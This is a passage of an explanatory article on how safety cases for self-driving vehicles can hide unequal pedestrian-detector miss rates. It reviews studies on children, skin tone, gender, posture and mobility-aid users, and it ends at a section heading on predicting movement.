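# Unequal Detection Errors Across Groups of People in Safety Cases

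## What is a safety case, and how does a detection error enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for oil platforms, aircraft and medical systems, and developers of self-driving vehicles have recently begun to do so too. A self-driving vehicle has to detect the people around it, partly by using a pedestrian detector, a program that finds people in camera images. Some detectors miss people in certain groups more often than people in other groups, and a safety case that reports only average performance can leave out this difference.

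*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on street images from Europe and the United States, in which annotators had marked the pedestrians as children or adults. Cascade R-CNN, one of the more accurate detectors in common research use, missed 5.12% of the adults and 26.57% of the children.

The images held 19,524 labelled adults and only 591 labelled children, so the adults largely determined the detector's overall miss rate of about 5.8%. If a developer had required the detector to find at least nine in ten pedestrians, it would have passed. It would have passed even if it had missed every child, because the overall miss rate would then have been 7.9%.

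### Hazard, risk and the rule for accepting it

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supply much of the vocabulary for road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO 21448 deals with systems that are dangerous without such a fault, for instance because they cannot perceive their surroundings well enough. A failure to detect a child usually falls under ISO 21448, because the camera works and the software runs as written.

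ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that arises from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Driving towards a person without braking is hazardous behaviour in this sense. The detector's miss comes earlier. It starts with a limit on what the detector can do, which the standard calls a performance insufficiency. That limit has no effect until a "triggering condition" on the road, such as a small figure in poor light, causes the detector to give a wrong output. Unless other parts of the vehicle compensate for the error, the vehicle then behaves hazardously. Harm follows only if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time.

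Severity is how bad the harm would be. Exposure, in ISO 26262, is how often the vehicle is in a situation where a failure could hurt someone. The consultancy Kugler Maag lists these two among the three ratings that engineers give each hazardous event. The third is whether someone can still control the situation and prevent injury. Exposure includes how often a car passes a school at closing time, for example, regardless of how its detector performs there. The same idea applies to groups of people. A child who walks to school along a robotaxi route meets the vehicles twice a day, while a neighbour who works from home may hardly meet them at all.

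Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. No vehicle on a public road is free of risk, so someone has to set a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for how much remaining risk is tolerable. ISO's examples include a maximum number of incidents per hour and a limit of one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. Another is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires developers to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. None of these examples specifies who bears the risk.

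The standard allows for this question because it defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable, in its context, by society's valid moral concepts. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, interpret this more loosely. They write that what counts as unreasonable depends on the organisation's appetite for risk, although they also want acceptance criteria to match societal expectations. A company and the parents along its route could easily disagree about which risks are unreasonable.

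### What a safety case contains

Safety cases became a legal requirement for Britain's offshore industry after the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended a new approach, and regulations followed in 1992. Rules for hazardous chemical plants already required something similar. Each offshore operator had to submit a document for every installation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, as HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes. The document had to demonstrate that the operator managed safety adequately and that its measures reduced the risk to personnel from major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level. After 30 November 1995, operating an installation without an accepted safety case was unlawful.

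A car's safety case takes the same form as a platform's, but the people at risk on a platform were mostly its own workers, while a car's safety case has to cover passers-by whom nobody can list in advance. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless vehicles, which also takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

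Wagner and Carlan divide a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and a rationale that connects the two. The top claim in their template for autonomous vehicles is that the automated driver is safe enough for its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer intends the vehicle to drive itself. A safety case breaks such a claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The argument is usually inductive, so the evidence supports the claim but does not prove it.

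Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the work of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, a claim is a "goal" and a reference to evidence is a "solution". A "strategy" describes the reasoning step between a goal and the goals beneath it. "Context" fixes the conditions and definitions under which the claim holds. An invented fragment for the detector above, with an invented limit of 10%, could look like this:

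- Goal: The detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for the vehicle's operating domain.
- Context: City streets by day and night; "reliably enough" means a miss rate of at most 10%.
- Strategy: Argue from the detector's results on labelled images of such streets.
- Solution: Test report showing a miss rate of 5.8% over 20,115 labelled pedestrians.

(A full diagram would have one more goal between the strategy and the test report, stating that the miss rate on the test images is below the limit, since GSN allows evidence to support only goals.)

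The test result meets the limit, but children appear nowhere in the fragment. The argument rests on an unstated assumption that the average miss rate is close enough to the miss rate for anyone the vehicle will meet. GSN has a symbol for assumptions, an oval marked with an A, which holds a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Stating the assumption there would have given a reviewer an obvious reason to ask for the results by age, but GSN does not require the author to state it. SCSC states that GSN documents an argument but does not establish its truth, and recommends that reviewers look for counter-arguments when they read each diagram.

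### How a detection counts as a hit or a miss

A camera-based detector takes an image and returns rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score. Cascade R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then uses a series of neural networks to classify them and refine their edges. Other detectors do both steps in one pass, which is faster but generally less accurate. In either design, the developer sets a minimum confidence score, and the software discards any box below it. With a lower minimum, the detector finds more people but also mistakes more objects, such as lamp posts, for people.

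To score a detector, human annotators draw a reference box around each pedestrian in the test images, and a program compares these boxes with the detector's. The program divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio known as intersection over union. If the ratio exceeds 50%, the pedestrian counts as detected.

The rule is stricter for pedestrians who appear smaller in the image. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 60% and the detection counts. If both boxes were half as wide and half as tall but still offset by 10 pixels, the overlap would fall to 33% and the pedestrian would count as missed.

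A pedestrian with a matching box is a true positive (TP), and a pedestrian without one is a false negative (FN). A box with no person in it is a false positive. False positives matter for safety too. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes unnecessarily. However, false positives are hard to assign to groups because there is no person in the box. Li and colleagues also labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so a correct box around a distant or half-hidden person could look like a false positive. They therefore compared groups only on false negatives.

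The miss rate is the share of the people present that the detector fails to find:

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

Cascade R-CNN missed 157 of 591 children. "People present" includes only people the annotators labelled, so the figure excludes anyone too small or too hidden to label.

The miss-rate gap is the difference between two groups' miss rates, in percentage points. For this detector, the gap between children and adults was about 21 points. Li and colleagues report it as the "equal opportunity difference", a term from research on the fairness of automated decisions such as lending. In lending, the measure compares two groups' chances of getting a loan, counting only applicants who would repay. In pedestrian detection, the good outcome is being detected, and every actual pedestrian counts. The equal opportunity difference is therefore the share of children detected minus the share of adults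 detected, which is the miss-rate gap with its sign reversed.

A bad detector can have a small gap. CSP, a detector designed for pedestrians, had a gap of under 13 points in the same tests, well below Cascade R-CNN's. But it missed half of the children, and its gap was smaller because it also missed 38% of the adults. A safety case that includes a gap therefore needs to include both miss rates.

### From an error rate to a risk, and from a difference to a wrong

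The miss rate of 26.57% was measured on separate images, so it does not mean that a vehicle would hit a quarter of the children it met. A moving vehicle takes many images a second, often carries radar or laser sensors as well as cameras, and may detect a child at 40 metres after missing the same child at 60. The scoring rule also counts a box that overlaps a child by 45% as a miss, though such a detection might still be enough to make the vehicle brake. Group risk, the expected harm per person or per encounter with a vehicle within one group, depends on all of these factors as well as on exposure and severity, so two groups with equal miss rates can face quite different risks.

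Wagner and Carlan sort safety measurements into leading and lagging indicators. Crashes and deaths are lagging indicators, which measure the remaining risk directly but accumulate only once vehicles are on the road. Perception failure rates are leading indicators, which developers can measure early and use to predict safety. These rates bear on claims deep in the safety case, so a detector's misses enter the argument near the bottom. Connecting them to the top claim requires further claims, for example about braking and the other sensors.

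Whether a difference between groups is discriminatory is a separate question. Li and colleagues use "bias" and "unfairness" for a statistically significant difference in miss rates, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. This usage is common in software testing, but statistical significance shows only that the difference is probably real. It doesn't show what causes the difference (children, for example, take up less of the image, which gives a detector less visual information) or whether anyone has grounds to complain about it.

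In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) propose a test that requires more information than miss rates. They ask who bears the remaining risk, who benefits and at whose expense, and whether anyone affected could reasonably object to the system's use.

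## Do pedestrian detectors miss children and darker-skinned people more often?

Pedestrian detectors miss children far more often than adults. Early results suggested that detectors also did worse on darker-skinned people, but most of that gap disappeared when researchers used more images or revised their results.

### The first studies

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight models on BDD100K, a large set of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The models were versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, trained to recognise people using MS COCO, a general image collection. The researchers compared skin tones using the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how easily skin burns in the sun. They grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker.

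When a person appeared small in the image, even the same annotator labelled their skin tone differently on different occasions. Wilson and colleagues therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, for instance 70 wide and 143 tall. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in BDD100K's validation images, which developers normally use to check a detector. In the larger set of training images, at least two of three paid online workers agreed on a label for 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people.

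On the validation images, the models scored an average of 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. The score is average precision, which rises as a detector finds more of the people present and draws fewer false boxes. A detection counted as correct only if it overlapped the reference box by at least 75%, as in BDD100K's own benchmark. At the more usual overlap threshold of 50%, the scores were 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people.

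So the models found both groups about equally often but drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people. A box with a 60% overlap passes the 50% rule but fails the 75% rule. A vehicle might judge the person's position less accurately from such a box, but it could still brake. The 75% rule is also sensitive to how annotators draw boxes. Boxes in BDD100K often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while boxes in MS COCO generally do not.

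Even the strict gap disappeared in a larger test. Wilson and colleagues ran the models on BDD100K's training images, which were new to the models, and the strict scores were 62.0% for lighter-skinned people and 62.2% for darker-skinned people. In an appendix, they report this result and suggest that it is due to either chance or some difference between the two sets of images. In the main text, however, they describe the gap as persisting on the training images, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix. When they excluded people who were partly hidden, a gap of 3.5 points returned. The original finding was also based on only 100 darker-skinned people, for whom they estimated the uncertainty in a single model's score at 17 points.

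Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, studied age and gender instead, using published results for 33 detectors on the INRIA Person Dataset, which contains photographs of streets and other urban places. Brandão alone labelled the 589 people in the test images, of whom about 7%, or roughly 40, were children. Of the 33 detectors, 27 missed children more often than adults, including the 24 most accurate. On average, the miss rate was about 4 percentage points higher for children, or 1.3 times the adult rate. Among the 24 most accurate detectors, it was about 7 points higher. The miss rate for women was about one point higher than for men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

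Most of these detectors are obsolete, and only two used deep neural networks, the technology behind current detectors. The age gap for those two averaged 11 points, but two detectors are too few to establish a pattern. The most accurate of all the detectors missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it still found more children than the runner-up did.

### The gap for children

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer detectors and far more people. They tested four general-purpose detectors, which recognise cars and traffic lights as well as people, and four designed for pedestrians. Their 8,311 images came from CityPersons, BDD100K, and the day and night halves of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators independently judged each person's age group and gender from appearance, and an arbitrator helped them settle disagreements.

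| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | general | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 |
| RetinaNet | general | 14.36% | 44.33% | 29.97 |
| Faster R-CNN | general | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 |
| Cascade R-CNN | general | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.44 |
| ALFNet | pedestrian | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.85 |
| CSP | pedestrian | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 |
| MGAN | pedestrian | 33.58% | 46.53% | 12.95 |
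| PRNet | pedestrian | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.56 |
| Average | | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults in every image set. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set, so the result does not depend on one badly trained detector or one unusual city.

Even the two detectors that missed the fewest people in both groups, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, missed children at about five times the rate of adults. Replacing CSP with Faster R-CNN would cut the miss rate by 24.4 percentage points for children and 32.5 for adults, so the gap would widen even though far fewer children would be missed.

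The average gap of 20 points is, if anything, too low, because it pools day and night images. Detectors miss more people of all ages at night, and about a quarter of the labelled adults appeared in night images, compared with about one in eight of the children. Pooling therefore raises the adults' average miss rate more than the children's. The gap was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 points at night, when the detectors missed an average of 63.20% of children and 37.72% of adults. However, the night figures for children come from only about 70 individuals.

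Gender made little difference overall. The detectors missed 21.52% of women and 20.32% of men on average, a gap that Li and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. The two rates were almost identical by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men. All eight detectors missed women more often at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. The cause is unclear. Women's smaller average height is unlikely to fully explain the gap, since height would also matter by day.

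### How the skin-tone gap disappeared

Li and colleagues used the skin-tone labels that Wilson and colleagues had collected for BDD100K's training images. In the August 2023 version of their paper, they reported that detectors' miss rate was on average 7.52 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people, and the press repeated the figure.

In a later version, the average miss rates were 29.71% for darker-skinned people and 30.15% for lighter-skinned people, a difference of 0.44 percentage points in the opposite direction. The three detectors with statistically significant differences all missed lighter-skinned people more often. RetinaNet missed 8.33% of lighter-skinned people and 4.44% of darker-skinned people, Faster R-CNN missed 5.91% and 3.30%, and Cascade R-CNN missed 5.21% and 3.04%. Three of the pedestrian-specific detectors missed darker-skinned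 people more often, by between 1.4 and 3.4 percentage points, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

Both the earlier and the later text include separate results for dry weather, and comparing them shows where the change came from.

| Detector | Earlier: lighter | Earlier: darker | Later: lighter | Later: darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50% | 33.68% | 4.19% | 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 8.77% | 33.16% | 6.56% | 3.81% |
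| Faster R-CNN | 4.74% | 2.95% | 4.59% | 2.60% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.04% | 2.78% | 3.93% | 2.60% |
| ALFNet | 34.66% | 36.98% | 34.90% | 36.92% |
| CSP | 52.90% | 57.12% | 53.05% | 57.02% |
| MGAN | 44.48% | 47.92% | 44.68% | 47.83% |
| PRNet | 51.59% | 52.95% | 51.99% | 52.86% |

YOLOX and RetinaNet account for nearly all of the change between the earlier and later results. In the earlier results, they missed a third of darker-skinned people and fewer than a tenth of lighter-skinned people. This difference contributed 6.4 points of the 7.4-point average gap in dry weather. In the later results, they missed fewer than 4% of darker-skinned people. The other six detectors' figures changed by at most slightly more than a point.

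Li and colleagues do not explain the revision. The later version's introduction even lists skin tone among the significant biases, shortly before it gives the gap of 0.44 points. The researchers probably reran the general-purpose detectors or replaced them with other trained versions, because adult miss rates in dry weather fell for all four of these detectors between the two versions of the paper (from 28.30% to 10.45% for YOLOX) but hardly changed for the four pedestrian-specific ones. This would not explain why two of the general-purpose detectors had done so badly on darker-skinned people in particular. Because both missed almost exactly the same share, a fault in processing some of the images seems possible, but this is a guess.

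The age gap barely changed in the revision. In dry weather, it fell from 21.95 points to 21.28.

The revised skin-tone result also fits the results in the appendix of Wilson and colleagues. With the same training images and 50% overlap rule, their models scored 93.2% for darker-skinned people and 90.7% for lighter-skinned people. Both studies rely on the same 789 darker-skinned people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It also covers only people who appeared large in the image. Annotators cannot judge the skin tone of people who are far away or in deep shadow, and detectors struggle with those same people. A gap among them could exist without showing up in either study.

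Recent papers still cite the old findings. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study of detection in fog and other bad weather, cites Li and colleagues for the claim that detectors are more likely to miss darker-skinned people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) credits Wilson and colleagues with finding lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Wilson and colleagues' model actually scored higher for darker-skinned people at night, though the night images included only 15 of them. A developer who took a skin-tone figure from a recent literature review could easily put a superseded number into a safety case.

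### Newer detectors

More recent evidence on skin tone comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), an audit of some 400 million captioned images from the web. Before labelling the people in these images automatically, the researchers checked whether their detector, YOLO11, worked better for some groups than for others. They measured recall, the share of people the detector finds, on two smaller sets of photographs in which the people had already been labelled by hand.

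In the Phase dataset, with 35,339 labelled people, recall was highest for people annotators perceived as White, but in FACET, with 49,551 people, it was higher for darker skin than for lighter skin. The differences were small, with recall in Phase ranging from about 82% to 83% across groups. Those percentages average over strict and lenient overlap rules. At the usual 50% overlap, YOLO11 found 98% of people in Phase and 95% in FACET. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the differences reflect the photographs and not the detector. That seems right for general photographs, but these are a poor substitute for images from a car's camera on a dark, wet street.

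Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, which came out in 2025, on street images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The images had no labels for age or skin tone, but they had labels for 17 points on each body, such as knees and elbows, so the researchers could compare postures. With a minimum confidence score of 0.25, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight, closed legs than for people with bent knees or open legs. The miss rate for people seen from the side, as pedestrians crossing the road usually are, was 3.0 percentage points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 percentage points higher than for people facing away.

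Obstruction had a larger effect. Miss rates were about 21 points higher on average when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, 12 points higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 5 points higher for part of the head.

### Why detectors miss children

Detectors may miss children more often because children look smaller in images. A child 1.1 metres tall who stands 20 metres away appears as tall as a 1.76-metre adult at 32 metres. Li and colleagues found that children tended to have small bounding boxes, and so did the people whom all the detectors missed. Small size and missed detections are therefore linked, but to test whether size explains the age gap, a study would have to compare children with adults who are equally tall in pixels. Brandão tried to reduce the effect of size by including only people who were near the camera and mostly in full view, and the age gap remained. This doesn't rule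 size out, because children still look smaller than adults at close range.

If size were the only cause, detectors would still find children, but later than adults. In the example, the car would travel another 12 metres before detecting the child, which takes about 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h. If detectors also have trouble with children's proportions or behaviour, they would still miss children more often than adults when the car was close.

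Training data could cause detectors to miss children more often. Children made up 3% of the people whose age Li and colleagues labelled, and they are probably about as rare in the images that developers use for training. Brandão points out that 18% of France's population was under 15 in 2018, and that many children are at school when photographers take pictures of streets. A detector that learns mostly from adults may become better at finding adult shapes than children's.

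However, detectors do not always miss whatever is rare. In the images that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, people with straight elbows outnumbered people with bent elbows by three to one, yet detectors missed the straight-elbowed people more often. People facing away from the camera were the smallest of the three orientation groups and the easiest to detect. (Most of the detectors had learned from other images, where the proportions may have differed.)

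Rarity can also affect training in two ways. A detector has fewer examples of a small group to learn from, and training gives the group less weight because it reduces the total error over everyone. Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of weight by making errors on darker-skinned people count three times as much. The strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points. Repeating the experiment with children would help show how much of the age gap developers could remove without collecting new images.

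Extra training narrowed one posture gap but widened another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the small version of YOLOv12 further on pedestrian images from CityPersons. At a minimum confidence score of 0.75, the gap between closed and open legs fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between side and front views grew from 4.7 to 7.2.

Brandão also suggests that children are harder to detect because they run, play and bend down to pick things up. Bent knees and open legs made people easier to detect, which counts against part of this explanation, though crouching may be different. Obstruction seems a more likely problem, because a parked car that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a small child. The effects of posture and obstruction persisted among people who appeared more than 110 pixels tall, so size alone doesn't explain them.

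Poor light widens the age gap but cannot be its main cause, because the gap was already 22 points by day. Among the general-purpose detectors that Li and colleagues tested, the gap was also wider in low-contrast images, where light and dark areas differ little. Rain raised the average miss rate by about 11 points for both adults and children, so the gap barely changed, though only about 20 of the children appeared in rainy images.

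In Li and colleagues' later results, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people at night (47.17% versus 44.01%). Low contrast had no consistent effect on which group was harder to detect. In low-contrast images, CSP and PRNet had more trouble with darker-skinned people, while RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN had more trouble with lighter-skinned people. Clothing covers most of a pedestrian's body, which may be why skin tone matters less here than in face recognition.

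Labelling mistakes are unlikely to have created the gap for children. The two annotators agreed closely on age, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.83 and 0.93 in the four image sets (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Random mistakes would also tend to shrink the gap. Adults outnumbered children by 33 to 1, so if the annotators had mistaken just 1% of the adults for children, about 195 of the 591 "children" would really have been adults, who are missed less often, and the group's average miss rate would have been lower. Mistakes related to size are more worrying because they could widen the gap. An annotator who takes small, distant adults for children adds people to the group whom detectors already tend to miss.

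Random mistakes in the skin-tone labels could hide a real gap in detection. The online workers judged skin tone from photographs taken in varied light, and only two of them had to agree on a label. Wilson and colleagues found a similar share of darker-skinned people in the workers' labels (22%) and in their own labels for the validation images (20.5%), but this does not show that the individual labels were right.

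### What research detectors can show about vehicles

All of these tests used publicly available detectors on single images. Companies that operate self-driving vehicles train their own detectors on their own images. Brandão also expects bias in real driving to differ from the measured bias because vehicles see each person repeatedly and often carry laser sensors (lidar).

Detectors that use other sensors may also miss some groups more often. Brandão warns that lidar detectors, too, learn from data in which some groups may be rare. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which detectors combining ordinary and thermal cameras generalised poorly because their training data were unbalanced. That is a reason to test such systems on each group separately, but it does not show that they miss children or any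 other particular group more often.

The average age gap of 20 points in research detectors cannot be applied to a robotaxi, because the size of a gap depends on the detector and its settings. The age gap ranged from 13 to 30 points among eight detectors tested on the same images. A developer can also change a gap considerably by adjusting the minimum confidence score. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised that score from 0.25 to 0.75 for a detector called F2DNet, the gap between pedestrians with closed legs and those with open legs grew from 2.9 to 10.8 points.

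The direction of the age gap is a safer guide than its size. Children appear smaller than adults on any camera, and parked cars hide more of their bodies. A developer should expect a gap until tests of the complete system, with its own cameras and settings, show otherwise. For skin tone, the research gives no good reason to expect a large gap among people who are close and clearly visible. But it doesn't show that a company's own detector is free of one, because that detector was trained on different images. Detection of distant and poorly lit people also remains largely untested.

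Li and colleagues chose age, gender and skin tone partly because annotators can recognise them in street images. They list disability among the attributes researchers still need to label.

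## Are wheelchair users and others with mobility aids detected less reliably?

Wheelchairs and walking frames are easy to recognise in a street image, but annotators of driving datasets rarely label them. Articles often treat three separate claims as one: that people who use mobility aids are missing from standard datasets, that detectors miss them more often than other pedestrians, and that automated vehicles wrongly predict their movements. Standard datasets do lack labels for mobility aids. Whether detectors miss these people more often depends largely on the images the detector was trained on, and the claim about movement rests mainly on an anecdote.

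### Missing labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) write in *X-World* that people with disabilities are "entirely absent" from large vision datasets, but elsewhere in the paper they call them poorly represented. The milder claim is easier to defend. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1% of people use a wheelchair. At that rate, about 200 of the 20,115 pedestrians whom Li and colleagues labelled by age would be wheelchair users. The real number may be much lower, but nobody can count them without labels for wheelchair use.

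*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) reports that well-known driving datasets such as KITTI, Cityscapes and the Waymo Open Dataset still mainly use broad categories such as pedestrian, cyclist and car. A newer dataset, *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, March 2026), contains street images from Gothenburg for detecting vulnerable road users. It has labels for pedestrians, bicycles, cyclists, e-scooters and e-scooter riders, but lists none for wheelchair users.

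Without labels for wheelchair users, a detector can't be tested on them separately, even if they appear in the images. Moura (2022) points out in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* that without data on disabled people, it is hard or impossible to find out whether an algorithm treats them differently. Labels would solve only part of the problem, since many disabilities are invisible. For example, a wheelchair label would not identify a pedestrian who crosses slowly because of a heart condition.

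Annotators also have to decide whether to include a wheelchair in the person's box, as they do with umbrellas and suitcases. If the training boxes leave the chair out and the test boxes include it, a detector can find the person and still be scored as missing them because its box overlaps too little with the test box.

### Detectors without special training

Zhang and colleagues published one of the few comparisons that include detectors with no special training on mobility aids. They added wheelchairs and canes to CARLA, a driving simulator, and produced 72,000 images from cameras around a simulated car and at pavement level. The images contained 224,951 pedestrians, including 18,803 wheelchair users and 25,575 visually impaired people with canes. They also collected 383 real images from the web, showing 264 wheelchair users and 209 cane users.

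The model tested was Mask R-CNN, which draws both a box and an outline around each person. The scores are average precision for the outlines, in per cent.

| Training images | Test images | No aid | Wheelchair | Cane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | simulated | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| Cityscapes | simulated | 19.4 | 1.2 | 24.4 |
| MS COCO, then simulated | simulated | 62.8 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| MS COCO | real | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
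| Cityscapes | real | 35.7 | 4.5 | 53.0 |

Detection scores were far lower for wheelchair users than for people without aids in every row, and extra training on simulated images did not close the gap. The high scores for cane users in real images probably reflect the choice of images, since web photographs and videos tend to show blind pedestrians alone and in the centre of the frame.

An outline can score badly because it includes part of the chair or leaves out a leg behind a wheel, so these scores are not miss rates. Zhang and colleagues show examples of wheelchair users whom the detector missed altogether, but do not report how often this happened.

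The type of wheelchair also affected detection. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues trained the detector to tell wheelchair users from other people. When the test images contained wheelchair designs it had not seen in training, its score for wheelchair users fell from 38.0% to 26.0%, while its score for people without aids stayed at about 64%.

### Finding a person and naming the aid

Detectors trained on real images of mobility aids are much better at finding the people who use them. In *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset of Mobility Aid Users*, Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues (2023) used a raised traffic camera to film people with wheelchairs, wheeled walkers, crutches and canes at a crossing on a university campus in Graz, Austria. They had help from 34 able-bodied participants. They trained versions of YOLOv5, a fast general-purpose detector, on most of the 12,186 images and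 tested them on the rest.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they counted separately the people whom the detector missed and those whom it found but put in the wrong category. The largest version produced these results:

| Group | Labelled in test images | Missed | Wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 3,058 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Wheelchair | 1,660 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Wheeled walker | 787 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
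| Crutch | 979 | 0.9% | 29.0% |
| Cane | 540 | 1.7% | 34.1% |

The detector missed people without aids more often than any other group. It rarely missed cane users but put a third of them in the wrong category. A cane is thin and easy to overlook. Even when Mohr and colleagues gave various neural networks the correct box around each person, the best network recognised 85% of cane users as cane users, while every network recognised more than 99% of people without aids.

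Mistaking a cane user for a pedestrian without a cane is fairly harmless for emergency braking, but it could matter more if the vehicle used the category to estimate how long someone needs to cross. Mistaking a person for a vehicle is more serious. Zhang and colleagues found that Mask R-CNN sometimes confused wheelchairs with bicycles and other two-wheelers. In *Disability, Bias, and AI*, Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) raise the same concern about the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".

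### The PMMA dataset

PMMA, which Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, is larger and divides people more finely. It contains about 28,000 images from a car park at Polytechnique Montréal and labels nine categories of pedestrian. The researchers took seven detectors already trained on MS COCO, trained them further on PMMA and tested them on 5,156 of its images. The table gives average precision at 50% overlap, in per cent, for the three best detectors overall.

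| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without aid | 66.2 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Cane user | 16.2 | 16.6 | 26.0 |
| Person in self-propelled wheelchair | 88.9 | 86.4 | 87.7 |
| Person walking with a walker | 46.9 | 71.6 | 33.1 |
| Person resting with a walker | 79.5 | 77.7 | 73.1 |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 39.5 | 61.3 | 55.8 |
| Wheelchair user and pusher as one unit | 98.3 | 97.1 | 94.8 |
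| Pusher only | 92.3 | 95.9 | 89.8 |
| Pushed wheelchair user only | 97.6 | 97.3 | 93.3 |

Six of the seven detectors scored higher for people in self-propelled wheelchairs than for pedestrians without aids. None scored above 26.5% for cane users.

In this test, a box counts as correct only if both its position and its category are right, so YOLOX's score for people with canes does not show that it overlooks most of them. Suppose an image shows ten cane users and ten pedestrians without aids, and a detector draws a perfect box around each person but labels all twenty "pedestrian". It would score zero for cane users despite finding all of them, and its score for pedestrians would also fall because half of the "pedestrian" boxes would be wrong.

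Something like this seems to have happened in PMMA. Liu and colleagues report that the detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians without aids, and wheelchair users with walker users. In one test clip, YOLOX and a tracking program returned 30,304 boxes for pedestrians without aids, while the reference labels contained 17,383. Across all nine categories, the surplus of boxes was only about 10%, so many of the extra "pedestrians" were probably people with aids.

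The setting was easier than a street. The people in the images were graduate students who took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, and none of them used a mobility aid in daily life. Someone who has used a wheelchair for years may sit and move differently. The camera filmed people from the top of a four-metre pole, whereas a car's camera would see them from much lower, often behind parked cars. All filming took place on one day, and one of the three recordings supplied both training and test images. The test therefore included no unfamiliar wheelchairs, which had caused such a large drop in X-World.

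Differences in labelling may also help to explain why models detected wheelchair users so well in PMMA and so badly in X-World, even after extra training. Liu and colleagues labelled the person and the wheelchair as a single object, which is large and has a distinctive shape. Zhang and colleagues labelled them separately, so Mask R-CNN had to trace a body that the chair partly hid. A box around both is enough for avoiding a collision.

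The results from Graz and Montréal show that detectors trained on images of wheelchair users can detect them well, at least in the place where the images were taken. They also suggest that wheelchair users are not inherently hard to detect, unlike small or half-hidden children, who may be.

### Predicting how people move

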